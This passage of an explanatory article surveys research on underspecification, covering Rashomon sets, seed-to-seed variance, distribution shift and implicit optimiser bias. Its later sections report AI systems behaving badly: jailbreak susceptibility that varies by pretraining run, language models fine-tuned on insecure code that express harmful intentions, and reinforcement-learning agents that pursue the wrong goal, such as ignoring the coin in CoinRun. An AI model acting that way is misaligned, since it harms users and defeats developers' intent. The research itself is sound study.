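Raising the tolerance $\varepsilon$ adds models to the set and removes none, so ambiguity and discrepancy can only rise or stay the same. In Apicella and colleagues' image experiments, ambiguity rose little beyond moderate tolerances, because a few good networks already accounted for most of the disagreement.

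The same tolerance can also be strict for one task and loose for another. One percentage point adds only 3% to the errors of a recidivism model that is wrong a third of the time. The best blood-cell network was wrong on 0.6% of images, so one percentage point would more than double its errors. Arslan and colleagues avoid this by setting the tolerance as a percentage of the best score. Marx and colleagues use percentage points but plot ambiguity and discrepancy for every tolerance, so readers can choose their own.

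Allowing more kinds of model adds candidates for the set of good models, but it may also produce a more accurate best model, which raises the standard for entering the set. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) searched several kinds together, including trees, neural networks and linear models, and kept those whose loss was within 5% of the best. It compared this mixed set with the Rashomon set of small decision trees alone. The trees tended to have a higher Rashomon capacity but were less accurate, and on two of the datasets no tree was good enough to enter the mixed set. On the COMPAS data, however, the mixed set was more accurate and also had the higher capacity. A low Rashomon capacity for one class of models therefore cannot show that firms using other classes would reach the same decisions.

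The number of models that count as good also depends on how performance is measured. Most studies compare models by their loss alone. Ganesh and colleagues propose letting developers require similar performance on every measure they care about, such as accuracy and the rate of false alarms. Each added requirement can shrink the set, but more than one model may remain. When Marx and colleagues also required a small difference in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, 102 of the competing COMPAS models still came within 1% of the best on that second measure.

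Marx and colleagues want developers to report multiplicity as routinely as test error. To interpret the figure, a reader would also need to know the tolerance, the class of models, the performance measure and the search method.

### Why disagreement is not the same as uncertainty

A prediction can be very uncertain even when all good models agree. Suppose that half of all borrowers with a certain credit history default, for reasons that no record captures. Every good model may estimate such a borrower's risk of default at 50%. The choice of model then makes no difference to the forecast, but nobody can tell whether the borrower will repay.

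For a borrower unlike anyone in the data, one good model may predict a 5% risk of default and another 95%. Each prediction looks confident, so a bank that has only one of the models sees no sign that they disagree.

Bayesian methods consider many models but give each a probability, so a model that the data make unlikely has little influence on the result. Marx and colleagues warn that a Bayesian sample may miss some competing models and so underestimate multiplicity. But ambiguity counts every model in the set fully, so an applicant counts as ambiguous if one tree in a trillion would reject them, even though ordinary training might never produce that tree. The average agreement between retrained models is a better guide to what the next training run would change.

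Another common method, conformal prediction, uses errors on past cases to put a range around each forecast. Watson-Daniels and colleagues consider this range separate from disagreement among good models, because it reflects how far new cases depart from the historical data.

Disagreement and error are still related. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that applies when networks differ only in their random choices and their combined confidence matches how often they are right. The average rate of disagreement between two such networks about equals their error rate, so if they disagree on 8% of images, each probably gets about 8% wrong. But this holds only on average, and every retrained network made some of the same errors on the chest X-rays.

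## Whether retrained networks behave differently outside their training data

Networks that score equally well on familiar data might still differ in how well they handle a new camera, an unfamiliar accent or an unusual request. But test scores also differ a little by chance because each test has a limited number of examples, so researchers have to separate real differences between networks from this noise.

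### The stress tests of 2020

D'Amour and colleagues published the best-known evidence in 2020, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They applied their retraining test to several kinds of network, comparing the stress-test scores of copies that had different seeds but nearly equal held-out accuracy. Before attributing a spread in the stress-test scores to underspecification, they checked how large it was, whether the held-out scores predicted it, and whether some copies were consistently better than others.

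For images, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On average, the copies classified 75.9% of the held-out photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. Some of the stress tests used heavily distorted versions of the same photographs, and another used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings. The team also tested 30 copies of a larger network, which all started from parameters learned in earlier training on 300 million images.

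| Test photographs | 50 copies of ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | 30 copies of the larger network: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
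| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 2.4-point spread for pixelated photographs is a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 points, which is a lot for networks that are indistinguishable on ordinary photographs. But nobody would deploy a network that gets 19.7% right, and pixelation gave by far the largest spread in the ResNet-50 column. On ObjectNet, the only test here with undistorted photographs of new scenes, the spread was 0.2 points.

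The larger network was more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed, and on altered contrast they differed more than ResNet-50's copies. The seed may not account for all of that spread, because the team also varied how it set the initial values of the last layer.

The medical results are closer to a decision that a regulator might face. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. They scored each copy on how reliably it ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation was expected, because the new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, and smaller tests give noisier scores. After allowing for this,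 the team put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 0.7%. Two of the copies also assigned risks in nearly the same way on each of the four familiar cameras but in clearly different ways on the new one. The experiment was small, with only ten copies and one new camera, but it tested a network intended for clinics, and clinics do change cameras.

The results for skin were weaker. Ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions seemed to vary more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but some skin types had few images. To test whether small numbers explained the variation, the team shuffled the skin-type labels among the images many times and measured how much accuracy varied within these random groups. Chance easily explained the variation for three of the four skin types tested. For the fourth, type IV on a six-point scale from light to dark, random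 groups varied at least as much only 3% of the time. With four tests, there is about an 11% chance that at least one gives a result that low by luck. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the results are too weak on their own to support a claim about skin type.

For text, the team used BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. Such a model first learns from a large general collection of text (pretraining), then learns a particular task from a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). The team pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times for every task, changing only the seeds. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 copies got between 96.0% and 96.5% right. The stress test used sentences about people such as a nurse or a mechanic, in which the wording settles the answer and the pronoun's gender should not matter. The copies'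 answers still followed the real share of women in each profession, with correlations ranging from 0.26 to 0.51 across copies. Copies that relied heavily on the stereotype were hardly more accurate than the rest, so the task did not require relying on it. Copies from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, which means that part of the difference arose before fine-tuning.

In another task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their held-out accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while their scores on a dozen stress tests varied much more. A copy that did well on one stress test was usually no more likely than the others to do well on another, unless both tests examined the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes the particular model tested, and that claims about an architecture or a learning algorithm need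 results from several seeds.

Their last case is a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. When doctors order blood tests, and which ones they order together, can reveal how worried they are about a patient. A network that relies on these habits may fail in a hospital with a different routine. The team trained 15 networks, using three designs and five seeds for each, then altered the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts in different networks. In two networks that differed only in seed, the alterations mostly changed decisions about different moments in patients' stays. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time of day scored just as well on ordinary held-out records. The most accurate network therefore did not have to rely on the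 time of day, whereas in a structural conflict it would.

### How much of the variation is luck

Three years later, Keller Jordan studied the same kind of variation in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (2023) and found that most of it did not reflect real differences in how good the networks were. He trained small networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs for four different lengths of time, with 60,000 runs for each. The fully trained networks classified an average of 94.42% of the 10,000 test photographs correctly, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. Many developers would take such a gap as a sign that some seeds produce better networks.

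Jordan divided the test photographs into two halves. The quarter of the networks that scored best on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. A developer who trained many networks and kept the one with the top test score would gain almost nothing on new photographs.

Jordan explains this with a hypothesis of independent errors. Some photographs are harder than others, so let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of training runs that get photograph $i$ wrong. Suppose that a network's mistake on one photograph makes a mistake on any other neither more nor less likely. Each network's score is then the average of many separate coin flips, each with its own bias, and the variance of the score is

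$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

One pair of photographs illustrates the assumption that errors are independent. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. Under independence, $0.362 \times 0.607$, or 21.97%, should get both right, and 21.83% did. Over the whole test set, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149.

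The small remainder gives an estimate of the real differences. If some networks were better in general, they would tend to be right on many photographs together, which would push the observed variance above the prediction. The excess here is

$$\sqrt{0.149^2 - 0.145^2} \approx 0.03 \text{ points},$$

and Jordan's estimate from the unrounded figures is 0.033. If one could test these networks on every photograph in the population, their accuracies would typically lie within a few hundredths of a point of each other. The result holds only for networks that have finished training. After a sixteenth of the full training time, the formula predicts 0.22 points but the observed figure was 0.56, so at that stage some networks really were better than others.

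Jordan also derives a rule of thumb for questions with two possible answers, which requires no retraining. If the average error rate is $e$, the variance in error rate between runs on $n$ test cases is about $e/2n$. A maker whose detector errs on 10% of 1,000 test cases should expect the error rates of retrained copies to vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, even if the copies are equally good. The proof assumes, for example, that when 30% of runs call an image a cat, about 30% of such images are cats. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that this assumption fails badly on two sets of images that differ from the training data, so the rule is unsafe there.

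Equally accurate networks can still give different answers. In one of Jordan's experiments, pairs of networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test photographs. Pairs with the same seed disagreed on 5.14% when Jordan multiplied a single parameter in one of the networks by 1.001 at the start of training. A manufacturer that retrains a network with the original seed after a minor software update could therefore get one as different from the first as if it had changed the seed.

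### Why both results can be right

Jordan names two exceptions to the rule that all seeds are about equally good, one of which is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation of real accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. D'Amour and colleagues also used the larger size, but the runs in their sentence task stayed within a point or so of each other on held-out text, so general instability cannot explain their stress-test results.

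The other exception is distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the real spread in their accuracy on five sets of photographs.

| Test photographs | Estimated standard deviation of real accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new set meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
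| ImageNet-Sketch, made up of sketches | 0.257 |

The networks were practically equal on ordinary photographs and measurably unequal on the shifted ones. Jordan could not say why.

This supports the premise of the 2020 work by D'Amour and colleagues, who needed copies that were equally accurate on familiar data. Jordan's result implies that fully trained copies usually are, to within a few hundredths of a point. The 2020 preprint already contained a small version of Jordan's test, which compared the spread between copies with the spread that would arise if errors fell on the copies at random. Chance could account for the spread on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a probability of 20% for the ResNet-50 copies and 47% for the larger network, but not on ObjectNet, where the probabilities were 0.2% or less. If the small differences in held-out scores are mostly noise, that would also explain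 why they correlate only weakly with stress-test scores.

Jordan's formula can also show whether noise might explain the result for pixelated photographs. For a given average accuracy $p$, independent errors produce the most noise when all the photographs are equally hard, and the standard deviation is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p = 0.197$ and ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, this is 0.18 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 13 times as large, so some copies really were more accurate than others on pixelated photographs.

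The two papers also agree on the size of the effect where their tests overlap, with both reporting about 0.2 points on ObjectNet for different networks. Shift therefore makes real differences between networks appear, but on some shifted data they are too small to matter. Their size depends on the particular shift, and a network that does well on one kind of shift may have no advantage on another. In Jordan's data, the networks' scores on ImageNet-R explained 14% of the variance in their scores on ImageNet-Sketch, and for every other pair of test sets the figure was below 1%. A maker could train many copies and keep the one that does best on sketches, but that copy would be unlikely to do better than the others on ObjectNet.

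### When held-out accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict the 2020 paper more directly. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data similar to its training data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a line, so held-out accuracy closely predicted accuracy on the shifted data. The line explained 99.7% of the variance for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected set of similar photographs, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, the length of its training or the amount of data usually moved it along the same line.

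The line is straight only after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues show why in a simple case with two classes. Inputs from the classes cluster around two opposite points, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with random scatter $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

$$\text{acc} = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert},$$

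where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. Now suppose the new conditions multiply the distance between the clusters by $\alpha$ and the scatter by $\gamma$, and also push the cluster centres in a random direction. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the weights of any given model, so the push has hardly any effect. That leaves

$$\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,z\right).$$

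The ratio $\alpha/\gamma$ is the same for every model, so the models lie on one line. If the ratio is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to about 87%, and one with 80% falls to about 72%. The derivation does not cover a shift tailored to one model, such as the one in D'Amour and colleagues' random-feature example.

Seeds can differ meaningfully even when the line is tight, because the line is fitted to models that range from poor to excellent. Suppose accuracy on shifted data has a standard deviation of 15 points across these models. A line that explains 99% of the variance leaves a scatter of $15 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 1.5$ points around it. A researcher who wants to know whether better models generally do better in new conditions can ignore 1.5 points. But when a certifier compares two copies with the same held-out accuracy, the line predicts the same shifted accuracy for both, so any difference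 between them comes from the scatter.

Models that perform equally well on familiar data sometimes differ greatly on new data. One dataset used by Miller and colleagues contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new one. The hospitals differ largely in how they stain and photograph the tissue. Large differences between models remained after the team averaged ten runs of each, so the random seed was not the only cause. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

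Later studies found datasets on which the line bends or slopes downward. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data on which models that did better on familiar cases did worse on shifted ones. They point out that researchers who always keep the model with the best held-out score would never notice this, because they discard the models that would reveal it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that one possible cause is the combination of wrong labels in the training data and inputs that are irrelevant to the answer. A model can use the irrelevant inputs to memorise the wrong labels, and its accuracy then falls when those inputs change.

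A maker entering a new market often has no labelled data from it, so it cannot directly fit the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy in that market. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a substitute that needs no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree with each other follows the same line. The maker can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to convert held-out accuracy into an estimate for the new market. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), this fails when the training data contain a misleading cue. Agreement then lies above accuracy, so the estimate would be too optimistic in the cases that most concern a certifier.

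Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to some other safety properties too. A system that makes errors on unfamiliar inputs can still be safe if it recognises them as unfamiliar and hands over to a person. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested how well 56 ImageNet models recognise unfamiliar inputs. This ability improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further.

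### Six speech recognisers

The clearest recent example of a large difference between seeds comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (September 2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy adapted the speech recogniser Granite-Speech-2B six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using a different seed each time. Every run began from identical parameters, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training.

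The word error rate counts a system's mistakes as a percentage of the words spoken. On held-out audiobook recordings, the best and worst of the six systems differed by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recorded speech, they differed by 8.57 points. A developer who chose the system with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks would have picked the one with the highest error rate on Common Voice.

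Error rates vary more when the task is harder, which might explain some of the gap. Ginjala and colleagues therefore expressed each standard deviation as a percentage of the average error rate. The result was 1.1% for easy audiobook recordings, 4.7% for difficult ones and 18.6% for Common Voice. They conclude that difficulty explains part of the rise, but the change of data explains most of it.

They also checked for the kind of noise that Jordan had found. For each system, they divided the error rate on its worst accent by the error rate on its best. They then enlarged the test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, which reduced the uncertainty from the limited number of recordings ninefold. If the differences between seeds had been test-set noise, they would have shrunk too, but the ratio's standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

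The differences affected some speakers more than others. In a second collection, Black speakers had the highest error rate, which varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. The usual margin of error, calculated from a single trained system, was 1.76 points wide. A published comparison of two products' error rates for Black speakers could therefore report a difference that would disappear after another training run.

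More data helped but did not solve the problem. Ginjala and colleagues compared the seed's effect with that of a design choice, how much the system compresses audio before the language model processes it. With 460 hours of training data, changing the seed moved fairness measures more than changing the compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours, it did so in only 6, though the seed still accounted for about 71% of the variation in differences between accents on Common Voice. The improvement may owe more to variety than to quantity, because the added recordings were more varied than the original ones, and the seed's effect had grown by more than a third between 100 and 460 hours of clean speech. Going through the same recordings three times during training did not help, and it slightly increased the seed's effect on the main measure.

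These results cover English, one family of models and a small number of runs. When the team repeated the test on a version with four times as many parameters, the results from three seeds differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. All the runs adapted an existing system, and the seed would affect training in more ways if the networks were trained from scratch.

### Language models from different seeds

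Pretraining is the most expensive stage of building a language model, so few researchers have repeated it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Changing the random seed changed both the initial parameters and how the software divided the text into batches. Models of the same size had much the same average accuracy on multiple-choice tests whatever the seed, except for two at the largest size. In both of those runs the training loss had suddenly jumped, which would have given a developer watching it some warning.

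The models agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and found about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models choose among four answers and would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a score of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Small models get many questions wrong, so they have more room to disagree, and the score could be higher for today's much larger models. Measures of gender bias also varied between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable and do not take the variation as proof that the models differ. The same doubt applies to some of the stereotype results from 2020.

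Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to study how such differences arise. They compared the probabilities that the models give to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. For two models $f$ and $f'$ with different seeds, Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence in a context $c$ as

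$$\text{conv}(c) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{f,f'}\big[D\big(f(c)\,\|\,f'(c)\big)\big],$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and becomes more negative as they move apart.

They found four phases over the 143,000 steps of training:

1. Until about step 16, the models give every token nearly the same probability, so they resemble each other.
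2. Until about step 256, they learn how common each token is and become more alike.
3. Until about step 2,000, they start to use the surrounding text, and each does so in its own way, so they move apart quickly.
4. From then on, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest never do, and they end about as far apart as they began.

The models' predictions of real text improved throughout, including in the third phase, so a developer who tracked only the loss would see steady progress and miss that the models were diverging. By the end, they agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they disagreed more on rare tokens than they had at the start of training. Rare tokens contribute little to the average loss, which may be why training does less to make the models agree on them.

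Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need to reach a certain size before different seeds lead to stable results. This would help certification, since commercial models are thousands of times larger than the largest one they tested. But the trend covers only five small sizes, and agreement on ordinary text may not extend to the unusual requests that matter for safety. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 safety-trained models with a billion parameters each and found that which prompts a model wrongly answers depends more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe. The correlations were 0.98 between models from the same run, 0.81 between runs on the same recipe and 0.78 between recipes.

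For much larger models, the evidence comes from fine-tuning. In 2025, researchers reported that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code could express harmful intentions on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how consistently this happens. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and further copies on secure code for comparison, using two seeds throughout. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions for behaviour from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

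After training on insecure code, two of the 12 models behaved significantly worse with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. The three mixed cases are weaker evidence of a seed effect than they seem. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, the score fell with both seeds, by 0.99 points with the first, which was not statistically significant, and by 2.06 with the second, which was. Two runs are also too few to show how much the effect varies. Size seems to matter more than the seed, since the two models that got significantly worse with both seeds each had more than 200 billion parameters.

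Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the fine-tuning early, because the models usually learned to write insecure code before their general behaviour deteriorated. But the safe stopping point could depend on the seed. Qwen3-235B, one of the consistent cases, showed no significant deterioration up to step 24 of 40 with the first seed, but only up to step 12 with the second. A developer who used the first run to decide when to stop the second would have stopped too late.

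## Which solution training picks when the data allow several

When the training data allow several solutions, the danger depends on which one training finds. A bad solution can do harm only if a training run finds it, and if every run finds it, it will be in every product. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say the outcome depends on inductive bias and on random effects such as the initial parameters. The speech recognisers that differed by seed are an example of random effects. A strong inductive bias instead makes retrained copies agree, whether or not they are right.

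A model with two weights shows how training picks one solution among several. The model multiplies one input by $w_1$ and another by $w_2$, and adds the results. In every training case the two inputs have the same value, and the right answer is twice that value. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fit these data perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard way to reduce the loss, changes each weight in proportion to its input, so here it changes both weights by the same amount. If it starts from $(0, 0)$, it ends at $(1, 1)$, whatever the order of the data.

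Suppose that only the first input matters, so the right weights are $(2, 0)$. When the deployed model receives the inputs 1 and 0, it outputs 1 instead of 2. Retraining it a hundred times, with the data in a different order each time, would produce a hundred copies with the same error. Someone applying the retraining test might suspect a structural conflict, in which accuracy on the training distribution requires the faulty rule. But $(2, 0)$ fits the training data just as well, and gradient descent would have reached it from a start at $(1, -1)$. The copies agree because they share a starting point, just as the epidemic forecasts agreed when every run began from the same guess.

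In this example, gradient descent consistently converges to $(1, 1)$, which has the smallest sum of squares of all the weights that fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses the general result that gradient descent on linear models converges to a solution with small weights. It calls this kind of bias implicit because nobody designed the algorithm to have it.

Other optimisers lead to other solutions. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared gradient descent with Adam, the usual optimiser in many applications of deep learning. In one task, gradient descent separated two classes with a straight line, while Adam found a curved boundary closer to the best possible one. Adam also did better on several datasets that contain misleading cues. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, in networks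 whose layers are all linear. Ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and adds weaker ones in turn, but the idealised Muon learns them all at the same speed. A team could therefore train a hundred copies from different seeds, find that they agree, and then get different behaviour from all of them by retraining with another optimiser.

### When the simpler solution wins

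Researchers often describe these preferences as a bias towards simplicity, but this explains little unless "simple" is defined. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every prediction method favours whatever is short in some description language, and so has a simplicity bias of some kind. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a more specific definition from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. It measures a solution's complexity by how precisely the parameters must be set to achieve it.

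The theory concerns Bayesian inference, which spreads weight over all possible parameter settings and shifts it as data arrive. After $n$ training cases, a setting's weight has changed by a factor of $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is its average loss on those cases. A solution is a region of neighbouring settings around a low point of the loss. Its total weight depends on the loss at the low point and on how many nearby settings are nearly as good. Only settings within about $1/n$ of the lowest loss keep much weight, and as $n$ grows, the share of settings this close to it shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-c}$, where $c$ is the complexity. A broad basin has a low $c$ because the parameters can move a long way without raising the loss much.

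The total weight is therefore roughly proportional to $e^{-nL}\,n^{-c}$. For a simple solution $u$ and a complex solution $v$, taking logarithms and subtracting gives the log-odds of $u$ over $v$:

$$\ln\frac{P(u)}{P(v)} \approx n\,\big[L(v) - L(u)\big] + \big[c(v) - c(u)\big]\ln n.$$

Suppose that $v$ is slightly more accurate, with a loss 0.001 lower, and that its complexity is higher by 5.

| Training cases ($n$) | Accuracy term | Complexity term | Log-odds of $u$ | Favoured solution |
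|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −10 | +46.1 | +36.1 | Simple ($u$) |
| 100,000 | −100 | +57.6 | −42.4 | Complex ($v$) |

Bayesian inference starts to favour the more accurate solution at about 54,500 cases. The accuracy term grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity term only in proportion to $\log n$, so inference always favours the more accurate solution once $n$ is large enough. With fewer cases, it can favour a worse solution even though the data single out a better one.

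In the case that matters for underspecification, the losses are equal, so the accuracy term disappears and the simpler solution is favoured at every sample size. With a complexity gap of 5, the odds in its favour are $n^5$ to 1, which is $10^{20}$ to 1 at 10,000 cases and $10^{25}$ to 1 at 100,000. More data of the same kind therefore only strengthen the preference.

Under the formula, the simple solution can be good or bad. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that it will often be bad in AI alignment, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A system that follows a shortcut could comply with its instructions in most training cases and be simpler than one that has learned those values. They add that compressing a model to fit on a phone or a robot would make the problem worse, because developers who do this usually give up some accuracy for lower complexity. But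 they also describe an experiment in which the simple solution was useful. Small transformers learning to fit straight-line relationships first approached a general method, then moved on to a more complex solution that memorised the training tasks.

Developers train large networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference, so applying the formula to them requires assuming that gradient descent tends to find the settings Bayesian inference would favour, and that further training steps have much the same effect as further data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that gradient descent need not find the most probable settings. The formula is also an approximation for large $n$ that leaves out smaller terms.

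The transformer experiment fits the hypothesis, and so does a test in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to this setting. It predicts that training moves from simple behaviour that earns little reward to complex behaviour that earns more. In a small grid world, the agent's performance improved in sudden steps, and the measured complexity rose at the same points. Both experiments support the predicted order of learning, but the exact odds in the table remain a calculation about Bayesian inference.

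### An agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, agents that earn the same reward in training can pursue different goals afterwards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The game generates endless new levels, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

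In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour, so a model can have one without representing it internally or wanting anything.

Running to the coin and running to the end of the level earned the same reward in training, and Langosco and colleagues class the failure as underspecification. Yet the behaviour was consistent across random seeds. CoinRun is a real example of what happened in the two-weight model. The data allowed both solutions, but the training procedure picked the same one each time, so comparing copies would not have revealed that another was possible.

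Even two parts of one system can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and a coin made no clear difference to them. The actor, however, had learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

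Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitutes that are easier to learn than the real goal, or that come up more often. In another of their games, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

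It is hard to predict which features an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more to it than shape. Brown and Young (2026) found the reverse in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents also searched mazes for coloured shapes, but shape usually influenced their later choices more than colour did. The two teams used different mazes and objects, and their contrasting results show that a bias found in one system may not hold in another.

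Within their own mazes, though, Brown and Young could predict most of an agent's choices. They trained 108 agents, some on one target and some on two in succession, and offered each agent every pairing of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. Nothing in training determined these choices, yet when the researchers scored each object using three quarters of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object it would prefer in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through a second stage that rewarded something else, and reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably. A developer who fine-tunes another company's model may therefore inherit preferences that do not show in the new training data.

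A system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that simply fails. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. They then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and lost more and more points, although it could observe its own rewards. An agent that did nothing, or moved at random, would usually have scored about zero.

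The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6. The examples were equally consistent with asking only for missing values and with always asking a question first.

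### Training on the levels that matter

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably, and more variation helped further. Only those levels showed which of the two goals earned the reward.

Such levels have little effect if they are rare. Suppose one training level in a thousand has the coin in an unusual place, and no level is worth more than 1 point. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.001 points per level on average. If training stops within 0.001 points of the best possible score, it may return that agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this and proposes a different training objective.

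An agent's regret on a level is the gap between the reward it gets and the most that any agent could get there. Minimax-regret training uses an adversary, a program that looks for the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and trains the agent on those levels. If the agent ignores the coin, its regret is high on levels where the coin is in an unusual place, so the adversary supplies more such levels until ignoring the coin is no longer a good strategy.

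Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works under ideal conditions. In the simplest case, the agent can see the whole level, so a perfect agent would have no regret on any level. If training reduces the worst-case regret to $\varepsilon$, the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it meets in use. Ordinary training limits only the average shortfall on the training mixture.

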